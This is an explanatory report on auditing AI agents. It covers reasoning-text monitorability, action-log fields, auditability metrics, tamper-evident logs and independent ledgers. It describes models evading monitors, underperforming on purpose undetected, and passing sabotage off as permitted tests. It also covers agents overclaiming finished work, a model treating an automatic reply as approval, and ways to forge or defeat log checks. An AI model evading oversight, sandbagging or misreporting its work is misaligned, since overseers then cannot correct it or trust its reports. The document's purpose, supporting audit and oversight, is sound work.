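OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, says Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that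 need little reasoning.

OpenAI says these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. But the system card also reports a decline in tests where nobody told the model to hide anything. Most of that decline came from shorter reasoning texts, some of them empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrowed when the texts were longer. An auditor therefore can't assume the problem arises only when somebody tells the model to evade monitoring.

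To measure how well models can control their reasoning text, OpenAI gave them ordinary benchmark questions along with an instruction about that text, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. This doesn't show that Astra disguises its reasoning in normal use, but it weakens an earlier reason to trust such text, that models could hardly shape it even when asked.

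Astra can also do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing any reasoning. OpenAI has no current plans to offer that setting, but the result means a short or empty reasoning text doesn't rule out a complicated action.

### Should audits use reasoning text at all?

OpenAI regards reasoning text as imperfect but worth preserving. In tests where it did not instruct models to evade monitoring, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Its strongest example is deliberate underperformance, since a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or chose not to. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, with several OpenAI co-authors, that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

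Others argue instead that audits should rest on records the model doesn't write. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that the model writes its plan and its report, while the harness records the tool calls as they happen. Smyth and colleagues want evaluators to compare final reports with trustworthy evidence from the whole run. OpenAI's tests support this view, because monitors with access to the model's actions detected far more sabotage than those with access only to its reasoning.

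An outsider may be unable to do an audit that depends on reasoning text, because they may lack access to it. Only 11.5 percent of the SWE-chat sessions contained any such text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the developers' tools had saved summaries. Apollo Research could read Astra's reasoning during two of its three days of testing, but could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's.

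The text may also become less useful. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year the text very probably won't serve its present purpose. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says some safety experts fear that other companies will extend Astra's reported design until models' reasoning is completely opaque. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

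The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different questions. The auditor should rely on the log and the gateway to establish what the agent did, even if a confident sentence in the reasoning text contradicts them. Records of actions often leave several explanations open for why the agent acted, and the reasoning text may be the only clue. If an auditor finds "I never opened this file" in the reasoning text, that is a good reason to check the log, but the absence of such a statement doesn't show that the agent behaved properly.

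Incriminating text can mislead too. In OpenAI's coding tests, monitors raised false alarms over improper shortcuts that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried and then reversed. The text was a fair record of what the model had considered, but the final code didn't contain the shortcuts.

### Why a plausible reason does not establish intent

If the contract in the employee's folder had expired, the agent's explanation is plausible, but the agent may still have left the contract out for another reason. If the log shows that the agent never opened the file, and the expiry date appears nowhere else it looked, the agent couldn't have known the contract had expired. If it did open the file, the explanation is possible, but the agent may instead have stopped early because the contract was long.

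An intervention test can narrow this down, but it can't establish the agent's intent. The experiment with the supplier's note would show that the note made the agent less likely to flag the invoice, but not whether the agent was trying to please the partner, took the note as evidence that the supplier was honest, or was following a pattern from its training without any aim that could be called intent.

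Smyth and colleagues face the same problem with false claims of completed reviews. Training may have rewarded convincing reports because graders couldn't tell them from finished work. Or the models may always have finished the work they reported in training, so they never learned to distinguish finishing from claiming to have finished. Either cause would produce the same false report, so the researchers define overclaiming as a contradiction between the report and the agent's own record, which requires no judgement about intent.

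Plausible reasons can also sway whoever is checking. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra described a forbidden change as a permitted test, and a monitor that could see the entire run didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag. OpenAI knew the change's purpose because it had assigned the sabotage. An auditor of the document agent has no such instruction to consult. The auditor may be able to use the records to mark "I read every document" as contradicted, but still not know whether the agent meant to deceive the employee.

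## What must an action log record?

To check a claim such as "I emailed the summary to the lawyer", an auditor needs a log entry that records the recipient and the file. If the entry shows only that the agent called the mail tool, the auditor can't tell from it whether the claim is true.

### One email, field by field

Zhao constructs a log entry for an email that the document agent sent on 4 March 2026. The version below adds a result and a policy decision.

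| Field | Example | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | doc-agent, version 2.4.1 | Another version may behave differently |
| Person acted for | The employee Alvarez | Shows whose request the agent was carrying out |
| Tool | Send email | Determines which rules apply |
| Exact arguments | The lawyer's address and a checksum of the attachment | Show what the agent sent, and to whom |
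| Result | Accepted for delivery | Separates an attempt from a completed action |
| Grant | g-5531, from the firm's authorization server | Leads to the record of who approved what |
| Policy decision | Allowed under policy P-7, version 3 | Shows which rule the harness applied |
| Time | 10:02:14 | Puts the email before or after other events |
| Shared identifier | tx-19 | Links the entry to other systems' records of the same email |

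The agent's log stores a checksum of the attachment, and the mail gateway computes its own from the file it delivers. If the checksums match, the auditor knows the two files are the same without needing another copy of a confidential document.

The authorization server issued the grant after Alvarez approved this recipient and this attachment. Zhao contrasts this email with one the agent sent to a press address. The entry for that email contains a confirmation from the agent's chat window but no grant. A log with a single field called "approved" would make the two emails look alike.

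Policy P-7 requires approval before the agent sends an email. The server logged Alvarez's approval at 10:02:11, and the agent's machine logged the email as sent three seconds later. If the two machines' clocks could differ by more than three seconds, the times alone can't show that the agent complied.

The shared identifier lets the auditor distinguish similar actions that happen close together. For example, if the agent emails the same file to the lawyer twice in a minute, the auditor can use the identifier to match each email with its own grant and delivery.

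### Two published field lists

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes technical standards for the internet. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a July draft on agents' identities and permissions, requires audit events to record at least seven things:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorization decision
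- the time and an identifier that links the event to others
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause

This list omits the agent's version, the exact arguments, the result and the grant. An entry that reads "send email, allowed" could meet the minimum without identifying the recipient. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and replaced it with a successor. According to Zhao, the successor's seven minimum fields still omit the arguments that determine an action's effect.

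OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for the data that programs record about their own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans, which are records of single timed operations, for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's list of attributes includes a tool call's arguments and identifier, and tool results can appear in the recorded message history.

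The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions were written for developers rather than auditors. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that they identify the agent and its version, which helps a developer trace a fault to a particular build, but don't cover who authorized the agent to act, under what limits, or whether the agent kept to them. The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release from it by August 21. Because the conventions are only a vocabulary, a given harness may not record a tool call's arguments even though a name for them exists.

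A harness that recorded everything on both lists would cover eight of the nine fields in the table. It would still lack the grant, the field that distinguishes the lawyer's email from the one to the press address.

### Five dimensions and ten metrics

Nian and colleagues derive their requirements for a log from the finding an auditor wants to reach. They write a defensible verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

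Here s is the action, such as the email, and c is the context in which it happened. ν is the judgement, comply or violate, under a stated policy. r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from later changes. Each part depends on one of the paper's five dimensions, and each dimension has two metrics.

| Dimension | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
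| Action recoverability (s) | Action coverage rate: relevant actions with at least one recoverable field ÷ all relevant actions | Record fidelity: average share of the needed fields that are recoverable, over the covered actions |
| Lifecycle coverage (c) | Lifecycle phase coverage: phases visible in the record ÷ all phases that occurred | Gap burden: total length of the phases missing from the record, in time or steps |
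| Policy checkability (ν) | Structural policy decidability rate: rules the record can settle ÷ all rules | Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution (r) | Attribution completeness: relevant actions whose whole chain is recoverable ÷ all relevant actions | Attribution chain depth: average number of links recoverable per relevant action |
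| Evidence integrity (σ) | Integrity strength: 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for signed | Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record |

The first two metrics have a simple formal definition. Let S be the set of relevant actions and R(s) the fields about action s that an auditor can recover from all log entries together. Let N(s) be the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct the action's outward effect, and C the actions in S for which R(s) isn't empty. Then

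coverage = |C| / |S|

fidelity = (1 / |C|) × Σ |N(s) ∩ R(s)| / |N(s)|, summed over the actions s in C.

Suppose the document agent performs 200 relevant actions in a month, and the log contains something about 180 of them. Coverage is then 180/200 = 0.90. Reconstructing an action takes eight fields, and the auditor can recover six on average, so fidelity is 6/8 = 0.75. The log contains the fields needed to check 13 of the firm's 20 rules, so the decidability rate is 13/20 = 0.65.

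These averages don't show which fields or actions are missing. A fidelity of 0.75 over 180 actions means 360 of 1,440 fields are missing. Every entry could lack the same two fields, so that the auditor can't fully reconstruct any action, or 45 entries could lack all eight fields while the other 135 are complete. Similarly, coverage would be 0.90 whether the 20 unrecorded actions were file reads or all 20 of the month's emails to outsiders. The firm also decides which actions are relevant, so it could raise its score by leaving out a kind of action that it logs poorly.

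Measuring what share of actions a log captures requires a count of those actions from a source other than the log. *Mandato* (2026), which proposes a system for enforcing signed permissions, describes a planned test that would count the calls reaching the services behind the system's gate and check what share have a log entry. During the count, the test would deliberately restart the gate and cut off its decision service. It would treat any call without an entry as a defect.

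### How one missing field leaves rules unresolved

For rules that a program can check, Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is unresolved if it requires a field that cannot be recovered from any step in the run that could contribute evidence about that rule.

By definition, a log can settle a rule only if the fields recovered from the relevant steps together include all of F. If one of those fields is missing from every step, the log can't settle the rule. Nian and colleagues say this result isn't deep, but it means that the choice of fields limits what an audit can settle.

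In the example, seven of the firm's 20 rules are unresolved. If the firm added one approval field containing the grant's identifier, the auditor could look up who approved what and when.

| Unresolved rule | Missing from the log | After adding the approval field |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each outside email with an attachment before the agent sends it | Approval | Checkable |
| The approval covers the exact recipient and attachment | Approval | Checkable |
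| A partner approves every deletion in the shared folder | Approval | Checkable |
| Nobody approves their own request | Approval | Checkable |
| An email containing bank details has two approvals | Approval, type of data | Unresolved |
| The agent sends nothing outside the firm after opening bank details | Type of data | Unresolved |
| No other agent sends email through the document agent | Requesting agent | Unresolved |

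An auditor can now settle 17 of 20 rules from the log, although it contains no more actions than before. Listing the missing fields for each rule lets the auditor find the most useful field to add before anyone changes the harness.

The proposition works in one direction only. If the log contains an approval for one email and none for the other 49, the field is recoverable from at least one step, so the proposition doesn't apply, but the auditor still can't tell whether the 49 complied. The 20 unrecorded actions cause a similar problem, because the auditor can't confirm that an email missing from the log followed a rule, even one that counts as checkable.

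Whether an auditor needs a field can depend on the values of other fields. Suppose a rule says that each outside email must have an approval and go to a permitted address. An email to a forbidden address breaks the rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the recipient field alone can prove a violation. The auditor needs the approval field only when the address is permitted. Splitting the rule into one for approvals and one for addresses keeps the auditor from calling an obvious violation unresolved because the approval field is missing.

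### Retries, refusals and approvals

Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and tries again, this time with a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected an honest mistake or reworded the message to get past the check. To find out, the auditor needs the first attempt, the reason for the refusal and both versions of the text.

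Refused actions also show what an agent tried to do. An agent that tries a forbidden address 40 times and then saves the file to a public folder is more worrying than one that only saves the file there, but a log of successful actions would contain the same single entry for both.

An approval entry should identify who or what replied. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as approval. If the log recorded only "approved", an auditor could not tell that the reply was automatic.

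*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes a reusable piece of code that writes a log entry before each action, another afterwards, and another if the action fails. Without the first entry, a crash during a call might leave no sign that the agent had started it. The design calls for recording each tool call's parameters, but the "before" entry in Yu's sample code contains only the time, the session, the function's name and the phase. Logging every action in that form would give full coverage but poor fidelity. Yu also recommends running permission checks before the audit code, so a refused call could go unlogged unless the check writes its own entry.

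Phase coverage and gap burden measure how much of this history is missing. A log that shows nine of a run's ten phases has a phase coverage of 0.9, however long the missing phase was. Its gap burden is 1 if that phase took one step and 1,000 if it took 1,000. An auditor can't tell from either metric whether a missing approval phase went unrecorded or never happened. Nian and colleagues suggest that harnesses mark the start and end of each phase, but they regard the problem as open.

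### Chains of responsibility

When several agents share a task, the log also has to show who passed it to whom. Suppose an employee asks the document agent for a summary, and the document agent asks a second agent to email it, which that agent does by calling the mail tool. If the log names only the second agent and the mail tool, the auditor can tell what sent the email but not that the task came from the document agent, acting on the employee's request.

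Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain. Depth is the number of links the auditor can recover, counting from the tool and stopping at the first gap. Suppose two emails each have a chain of four links, and the auditor can recover all four for one email but only the first two for the other. Completeness is then 1/2, and the average depth is (4 + 2)/2 = 3. If a log names the tool, the document agent and the employee but omits the second agent, the depth is 1 because the gap comes right after the tool, even though the auditor knows which person made the request.

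Some outcomes can't be traced through a single chain of delegation. For example, one agent might leave a confidential file in a shared folder and another might publish it, though neither delegated anything to the other. For such cases, Nian and colleagues propose that the auditor reconstruct the part of the network through which the agents influenced each other. The log therefore has to record what each step relied on as well as what it did, for instance that the second agent read the file the first had written. Identifying the components involved doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

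The IETF draft recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain, including delegated authority and intermediate calls, but none of its seven minimum fields records the intermediate agents. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from May, proposes linking the separate records of users, agents and outside services into one trail. Until such links are common, an auditor may have to match entries from several companies by time and content.

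If the logs are gone, an auditor may still be able to work out from the text which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues report on implicit execution tracing, a method some of them developed that slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each part of a joint text. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned about 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, it scored only 21.5 to 24.5 percent at identifying agents, though the alternatives scored at most 4.2 percent. The method has to be running when the agents write the text, and it can't show which agent sent an email.

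### What recording costs

A gate that checks each tool call before execution can log blocked calls as well as completed ones. Nian and colleagues describe one such gate, Aegis, which two of them built with another researcher. Aegis searches a call's arguments for signs of risk and applies the organization's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision.

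Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99 percent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds extra. At the median, 100 tool calls would take about a second longer, while a model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls.

The 1.2 percent false alarm rate comes from only six of the 500 harmless calls. If those calls were a random sample of real work, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.6 percent. But they were mostly routine operations such as database queries and file reads, and a real workload with more unusual calls could trigger more false alarms. Even at 1.2 percent, a firm whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would have 120 false alarms a day. The measured delay excludes the time a person takes to review a held call.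 The attacks were a chosen set, so blocking all 48 gives little idea of how many others would get through.

The more important gap for an audit is that the test measured speed and blocking, but not how completely or accurately the log recorded actions. A gate can record only the calls that pass through it. If the document agent writes a summary to the shared folder, Aegis could record the write but not the sync job that later publishes the file to the client portal.

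Other projects' timings suggest that writing an entry takes much less time than judging the action. In *Governed MCP* (2026), writing the audit record took 0.73 microseconds, while a model-based check of the call's meaning took about 358 milliseconds. But that system doesn't wait to save each entry to disk, which would take about a millisecond. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that checking a local tool call takes under a millisecond, plus 150 to 500 milliseconds if a model also examines it. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), all the checks for a request with one tool call took about 0.17 milliseconds on a single laptop, but the paper didn't test the system under heavy load.

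These systems do different amounts of work, so their times aren't a fair way to rank them. But the times weaken the objection that detailed logging would make agents too slow. Storage, privacy and staff time for reviews are likely to be bigger problems than the time it takes to write the log.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish a short description of what their logs can support. Their Auditability Card has six questions, which they answer for Aegis as an illustration:

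1. Which relevant actions does the system record? Tool calls, with the fields listed above.
2. Which phases does it cover? Allowed, blocked, held and approved calls, but not chains of delegation.
3. Which policies can a program check? Configurable rules, with the decision stored beside each call.
4. What chain of responsibility is available? The immediate executor and the session, but only part of what came before.
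5. What protects the record? Signatures and a hash chain, the highest level on their scale.
6. What happens when logs are missing? Aegis has no way to recover them and depends on outside evidence.

The paper suggests that agent frameworks generate part of the card from their settings and that marketplaces for agent skills require this kind of information before publication. A buyer could learn from the fourth answer that Aegis alone won't show which person or agent started a delegated task.

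But developers fill in the card themselves, and it has no entry for any of the ten metrics. A developer could write "full arguments" for a log that covers every call or for one that misses a fifth of them. The card would be more useful if it included the measured coverage, the test used to measure it, and a list of the rules that can't be checked from the log.

### Are five dimensions enough?

Nian and colleagues argue that the five parts of the verdict require exactly five dimensions. They say that each dimension can fail while the others hold, and that any proposed sixth is either part of an existing dimension or, like privacy, a constraint on how to design the log. They place timeliness under policy checkability and interpretability largely under record fidelity.

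The argument depends on the researchers' choice of which parts a verdict has. Including the date by which the auditor reached the verdict, for example, would require another part. Timeliness is also a weak point because an execution counts as auditable if seven of the ten metrics meet limits set by the organization, and detection latency isn't one of the seven. An execution could therefore qualify even if its log revealed a violation only two years later. The paper also gives no guidance on where to set the limits, so two firms can both call their agents auditable and mean very different things.

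The ten metrics also don't measure whether a system exposes its evidence, although Nian and colleagues' definition of an auditable system requires it to. A firm could keep a perfect log, refuse to show it to anyone outside, and still score full marks. Zhao later explicitly required that the records for a claim be obtainable from named writers.

The five dimensions can also be interpreted very broadly. In a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, Nian and colleagues found a skill containing an instruction to change the agent's long-term memory file. They classed this as a problem of evidence integrity, although the file shapes the agent's later behaviour and isn't an audit record. If evidence integrity can cover this, it is hard to think of a finding that would show a sixth dimension was needed.

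Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof that their five dimensions are complete, and that agents with physical effects or real-time safety limits might need more. The five are still a useful checklist, since a log that fails on any of them leaves a specific question unanswered. They are less convincing as a guarantee, because a signed log gets the top score for integrity even if the harness never recorded the email to the press. The signature protects only what is in the log. Zhao therefore separates integrity from completeness and requires a second record, which the agent doesn't write, to test for missing entries.

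## Can an outsider trust the log?

The firm's log may contain every field an auditor wants, but the harness wrote it and the firm stores it. An outsider, such as a client whose bank details have leaked, has reason to ask whether the harness wrote a false entry, or no entry, when the agent acted, and whether somebody edited the log afterwards. A seal can only help detect the later edits.

### How seals work

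An append-only log allows new entries but not changes or deletions. A database enforces this with permissions that let the account writing the log insert rows but not update or delete them. The database's owner can lift that restriction, so an outsider still has to trust the owner.

A hash chain doesn't prevent edits, but it can expose them. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short checksum that changes if even one character of the text does. Each entry's checksum covers the entry and the checksum before it:

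hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ followed by entry i)

Suppose the log of the document agent has three entries. (The checksums here are invented and shortened. Real ones often have 64 characters.)

| Entry | Text | Previous checksum | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05, read the client's folder | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02:14, emailed the summary to the press | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | 10:03:40, saved the summary in the shared folder | b05a | 42d9 |

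Somebody at the firm later changes "the press" in entry 2 to "the lawyer". The checksum of the new text is 91f3, which doesn't match the stored b05a. If the editor replaces b05a with 91f3, entry 3's checksum no longer matches. But an editor who can write to the whole log can recompute that checksum too, producing a consistent chain that ends in d66c. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

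The outsider can detect either change only if they know the original last checksum. A hash chain therefore needs checkpoints, which are copies of recent checksums held by another party. If the client received 42d9 that evening, neither the rewritten log nor the shortened one would match it. A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it, so a firm that sends one every evening can still rewrite the current day's log. A public timestamping service can also sign a checksum together with the time. If the firm then rewrote its log, the new checksum could only get a later timestamp.

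The harness signs log entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed them. This stops people without the private key from forging entries, but whoever holds it can rewrite the log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above hash-chained ones because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. That is true of an entry's origin, but their scale doesn't account for who holds the key or whether anyone else has a checkpoint. If a harness signs each entry separately without chaining them, the log gets the top score even though somebody could delete an entry without a trace.

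### Sealing a false record

If the harness had written "the lawyer" in entry 2 from the start, the chain, signature and checkpoint would all verify.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with aider, an open-source coding agent. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's record and made the program falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a claim that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The chain verified on all 28 records, as it was almost bound to, because it was computed from whatever aider wrote. The number of runs therefore adds little to the argument.

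A more informative fault, which nobody had planted, was in SWE-agent, another coding agent. Its harness accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects them all and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. It also records nothing when it rejects a call for containing an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved records were missing 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, spread across 19 runs. The harness had rejected at least 35 of the 37, so those calls had changed nothing. But an auditor checking what the agent had attempted would have seen no sign that calls were missing.

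The researchers found 33 records that would mislead a reader among 365 that they had not altered, and 31 of the 33 came from one program, SWE-agent.

Dai and colleagues also searched the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, most of them for coding, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks keep an append-only log, and one of those adds a checksum, but the framework itself writes both the log and the checksum. The other thirteen keep no such log.

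Language models did most of this search. Claude Sonnet 5 examined each framework three times and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro repeated the work and also found no such record. People checked a sample of 33 verdicts, none about this property, and agreed with 26, just short of the 80 percent the researchers had required. The search also left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen projects were nearly dormant, so the result is weak evidence about agents in general. A firm can also add an independent record to a framework that lacks one, such as the record the mail gateway keeps for the document agent.

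### What readers can tell from the log alone

An experienced reader might notice a problem in a log even without another record to compare it with. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks. Eight tasks reproduced faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from open-source projects. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for 140 primary runs. They then repeated the 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did 84 runs with GPT-5.5 across three of the harnesses.

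Three models read the records of the primary runs. Each also received the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written. The models had to identify the fault the agent was working on and quote their evidence. A program then traced each quotation to its source and counted it as corroborated if it came from anything except the agent's own words. This standard is lenient because it accepts tool output saved by the harness.

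In a separate test, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each copy. They then showed readers the altered and original versions separately. People repeated parts of both tests.

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged unaltered records | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
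| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% | Not measured | Not measured |

The records helped the models name the fault. With only the final code, no model named it in more than 17 percent of runs. But some of the improvement came from the two items from outside the harness, since Sonnet named the fault in 64 percent of runs with those alone. Sonnet was also diagnosing its own runs in the primary set, although it did almost as well on the GPT-5.5 runs, at 88 percent.

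The readers were much worse at detecting alterations. Gemini caught the most, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered records. If 50 of a firm's 1,000 logs were altered, an auditor would get about 24 correct alarms and 49 false ones at Sonnet's rates, compared with about 43 correct and 396 false at Gemini's.

These rates apply to careful alterations, and clumsier ones would probably be easier to catch. The researchers had refined their method until Sonnet, shown both versions side by side, could pick out the altered one only 57.5 percent of the time.

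The answer an auditor gets also depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether aider's deliberately falsified records were faithful, Sonnet objected to the false claim about the tests in all 14 records that contained it. Sonnet never objected when asked only what had happened, and each time quoted the claim as the agent's own report. Missing replies were harder to spot. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones, and DeepSeek objected to honest records more often than to incomplete ones.

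Giving the models an independent record of the run hardly changed how often they named the fault. The researchers didn't test whether the record helped the models find alterations; they used a program for that instead.

### Comparing two records in both directions

Suppose the document agent's log lists emails tx-19, tx-20 and tx-23, while the mail gateway lists tx-19, tx-20 and tx-21. An auditor who looks up each gateway entry in the log will find that tx-21 is missing. Looking up each log entry at the gateway will show that tx-23 has no matching delivery. The auditor needs both searches, because each finds a mismatch that the other can't. A mismatch doesn't prove falsification, since tx-23 may still be waiting in a queue.

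Dai and colleagues applied this to whole runs. A harness must communicate with its model and act on its surroundings, so they recorded both using programs outside its control. One sat between the harness and the model and copied every request and reply. Another logged each process the harness started and each file it changed. The ledger was append-only and hash-chained, with a public timestamp on its latest entry.

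A program then split the harness's record into items, such as one reply or one tool result, and searched for each in the ledger. Any item without a match might have been fabricated or rewritten. The program also searched the harness's record for each item in the ledger to find omissions.

Some mismatches had innocent causes. For instance, when a run ends, the harness may save a final tool result that it never sends to the model, so the ledger of model traffic has no copy. The program therefore needed a list of exemptions. The researchers finalized the list before they ran GPT-5.5 so that they couldn't adjust it to fit the results.

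| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged for unmatched items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all of them |

The GPT-5.5 results are the most convincing because the rules were set beforehand. There were no false alarms in 84 records, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.5 percent, and the uncertainty is greater than that because all the records came from the same fourteen tasks. In the DeepSeek runs, which used a new format, a third of the honest records triggered an alarm until the researchers extended the exemptions. An auditor should expect to make similar adjustments for a new harness.

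The zeros cover only the search for items that the ledger lacked. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, correctly, because those records lacked some of SWE-agent's tool calls. To check that the rules weren't too permissive, the researchers compared each of 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, and the program flagged every one.

Exemptions can also let forged records pass. In one missed case, an altered record contained a copy of a test result with "failed" changed to "passed". The program detected the mismatch but discarded it under an exemption for shortened tool output.

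Dai and colleagues next gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add an undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text. In the other 35, it reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and the program accepted every one because it checked only whether the text had appeared in the run. A stricter version, which let each ledger item match only once, with an exception for repeated tool output, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness. For the document agent's emails, matching by shared identifier would catch copied entries, since each would either repeat an identifier or have one the gateway had no record of.

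A harness can also give the model and the log the same false information. In another experiment, the researchers changed failing test results to passing ones before either the model or the record received them. The ledger of model traffic then matched the harness's record because both contained the false results. The other part of the ledger included each process's exit code, the number a program returns to indicate whether it succeeded. Those codes exposed all 11 runs with changed results, with no false alarms in 14 normal runs. An auditor therefore needs a record of both what happened in the environment and what passed between the harness and the model.

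The extra storage was moderate. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times their space the way the researchers stored it.

### What an independent record misses

An independent record, like a gate's log, covers only the routes that pass through its recorder, so the firm's mail gateway has no entry for anything the sync job publishes. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues put each harness in a restricted network whose only exit was the program that logged model traffic, and no connection succeeded by any other route.

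Such restrictions can disrupt the agent. When the researchers first confined aider, it could no longer download a file of model settings and fell back to a much lower limit on reply length. Seven runs ended after one call to the model. The failure also revealed a connection that would belong in the agent's inventory.

Even on a covered route, the comparison ignored items shorter than 20 characters, and a command that deletes a folder can be shorter than that. The ledger would still show that the process had started, but the two searches didn't compare that part of the ledger with the harness's record.

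Shared accounts are another weakness. If the document agent sends mail from Alvarez's own account, the gateway can show that an email left but not whether Alvarez or the agent sent it. The ledger had a related flaw in the earlier runs because its two recording programs shared one database account. The harness inherited the login details, so it could have inserted entries that appeared to come from the outside recorder, though none of the five harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave each program its own account and configured the database to reject entries made in another's name.

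The keeper of an independent record can also make mistakes. One run produced a record with 4.5 million unusual character codes, which crashed both recording programs, so the researchers had to rebuild that run's chain from files on disk. They had a good reason, but an outsider couldn't tell an honest repair from a rewrite without an earlier checkpoint.

Collusion is harder to rule out because whoever runs the sandbox could alter the ledger, so the researchers assume that person is honest. As a check, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. But for the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The copies also cover only communication with the model, so they couldn't be used to detect whether someone had deleted a file operation from the ledger.

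How independent a record is depends on whom the auditor suspects. A firm that wants to check its agent can use the mail gateway's record, because the agent doesn't control the gateway. A client who suspects the firm would do better to get the delivery record from the lawyer's mail provider, because the firm runs both the agent and the gateway. A second record can contradict a log or support particular entries, but it doesn't make the history complete. There is a formal proof that a log written by the agent alone cannot support a claim of full compliance.

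### When the logs are lost

If the harness's log is missing, an independent record may be able to replace much of it. Dai and colleagues gave the three models only what the sandbox had captured from outside, along with the test output and the code. The models named the fault in 86, 70 and 73 percent of the primary runs, only four to eight points less than with the harness's record. (The captured material included what the harness had printed on the screen, so it wasn't entirely free of the harness's own claims.)

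Sometimes an auditor has only the final text, for example after someone has pasted the work of several agents into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains how the auditor can then use implicit execution tracing, which marks each agent's text with a secret key.

1. Before the model chooses a token, the agent's key slightly raises the chances of some tokens and lowers those of others. The pattern changes with the preceding text, so a reader doesn't see the same favourite words again and again.
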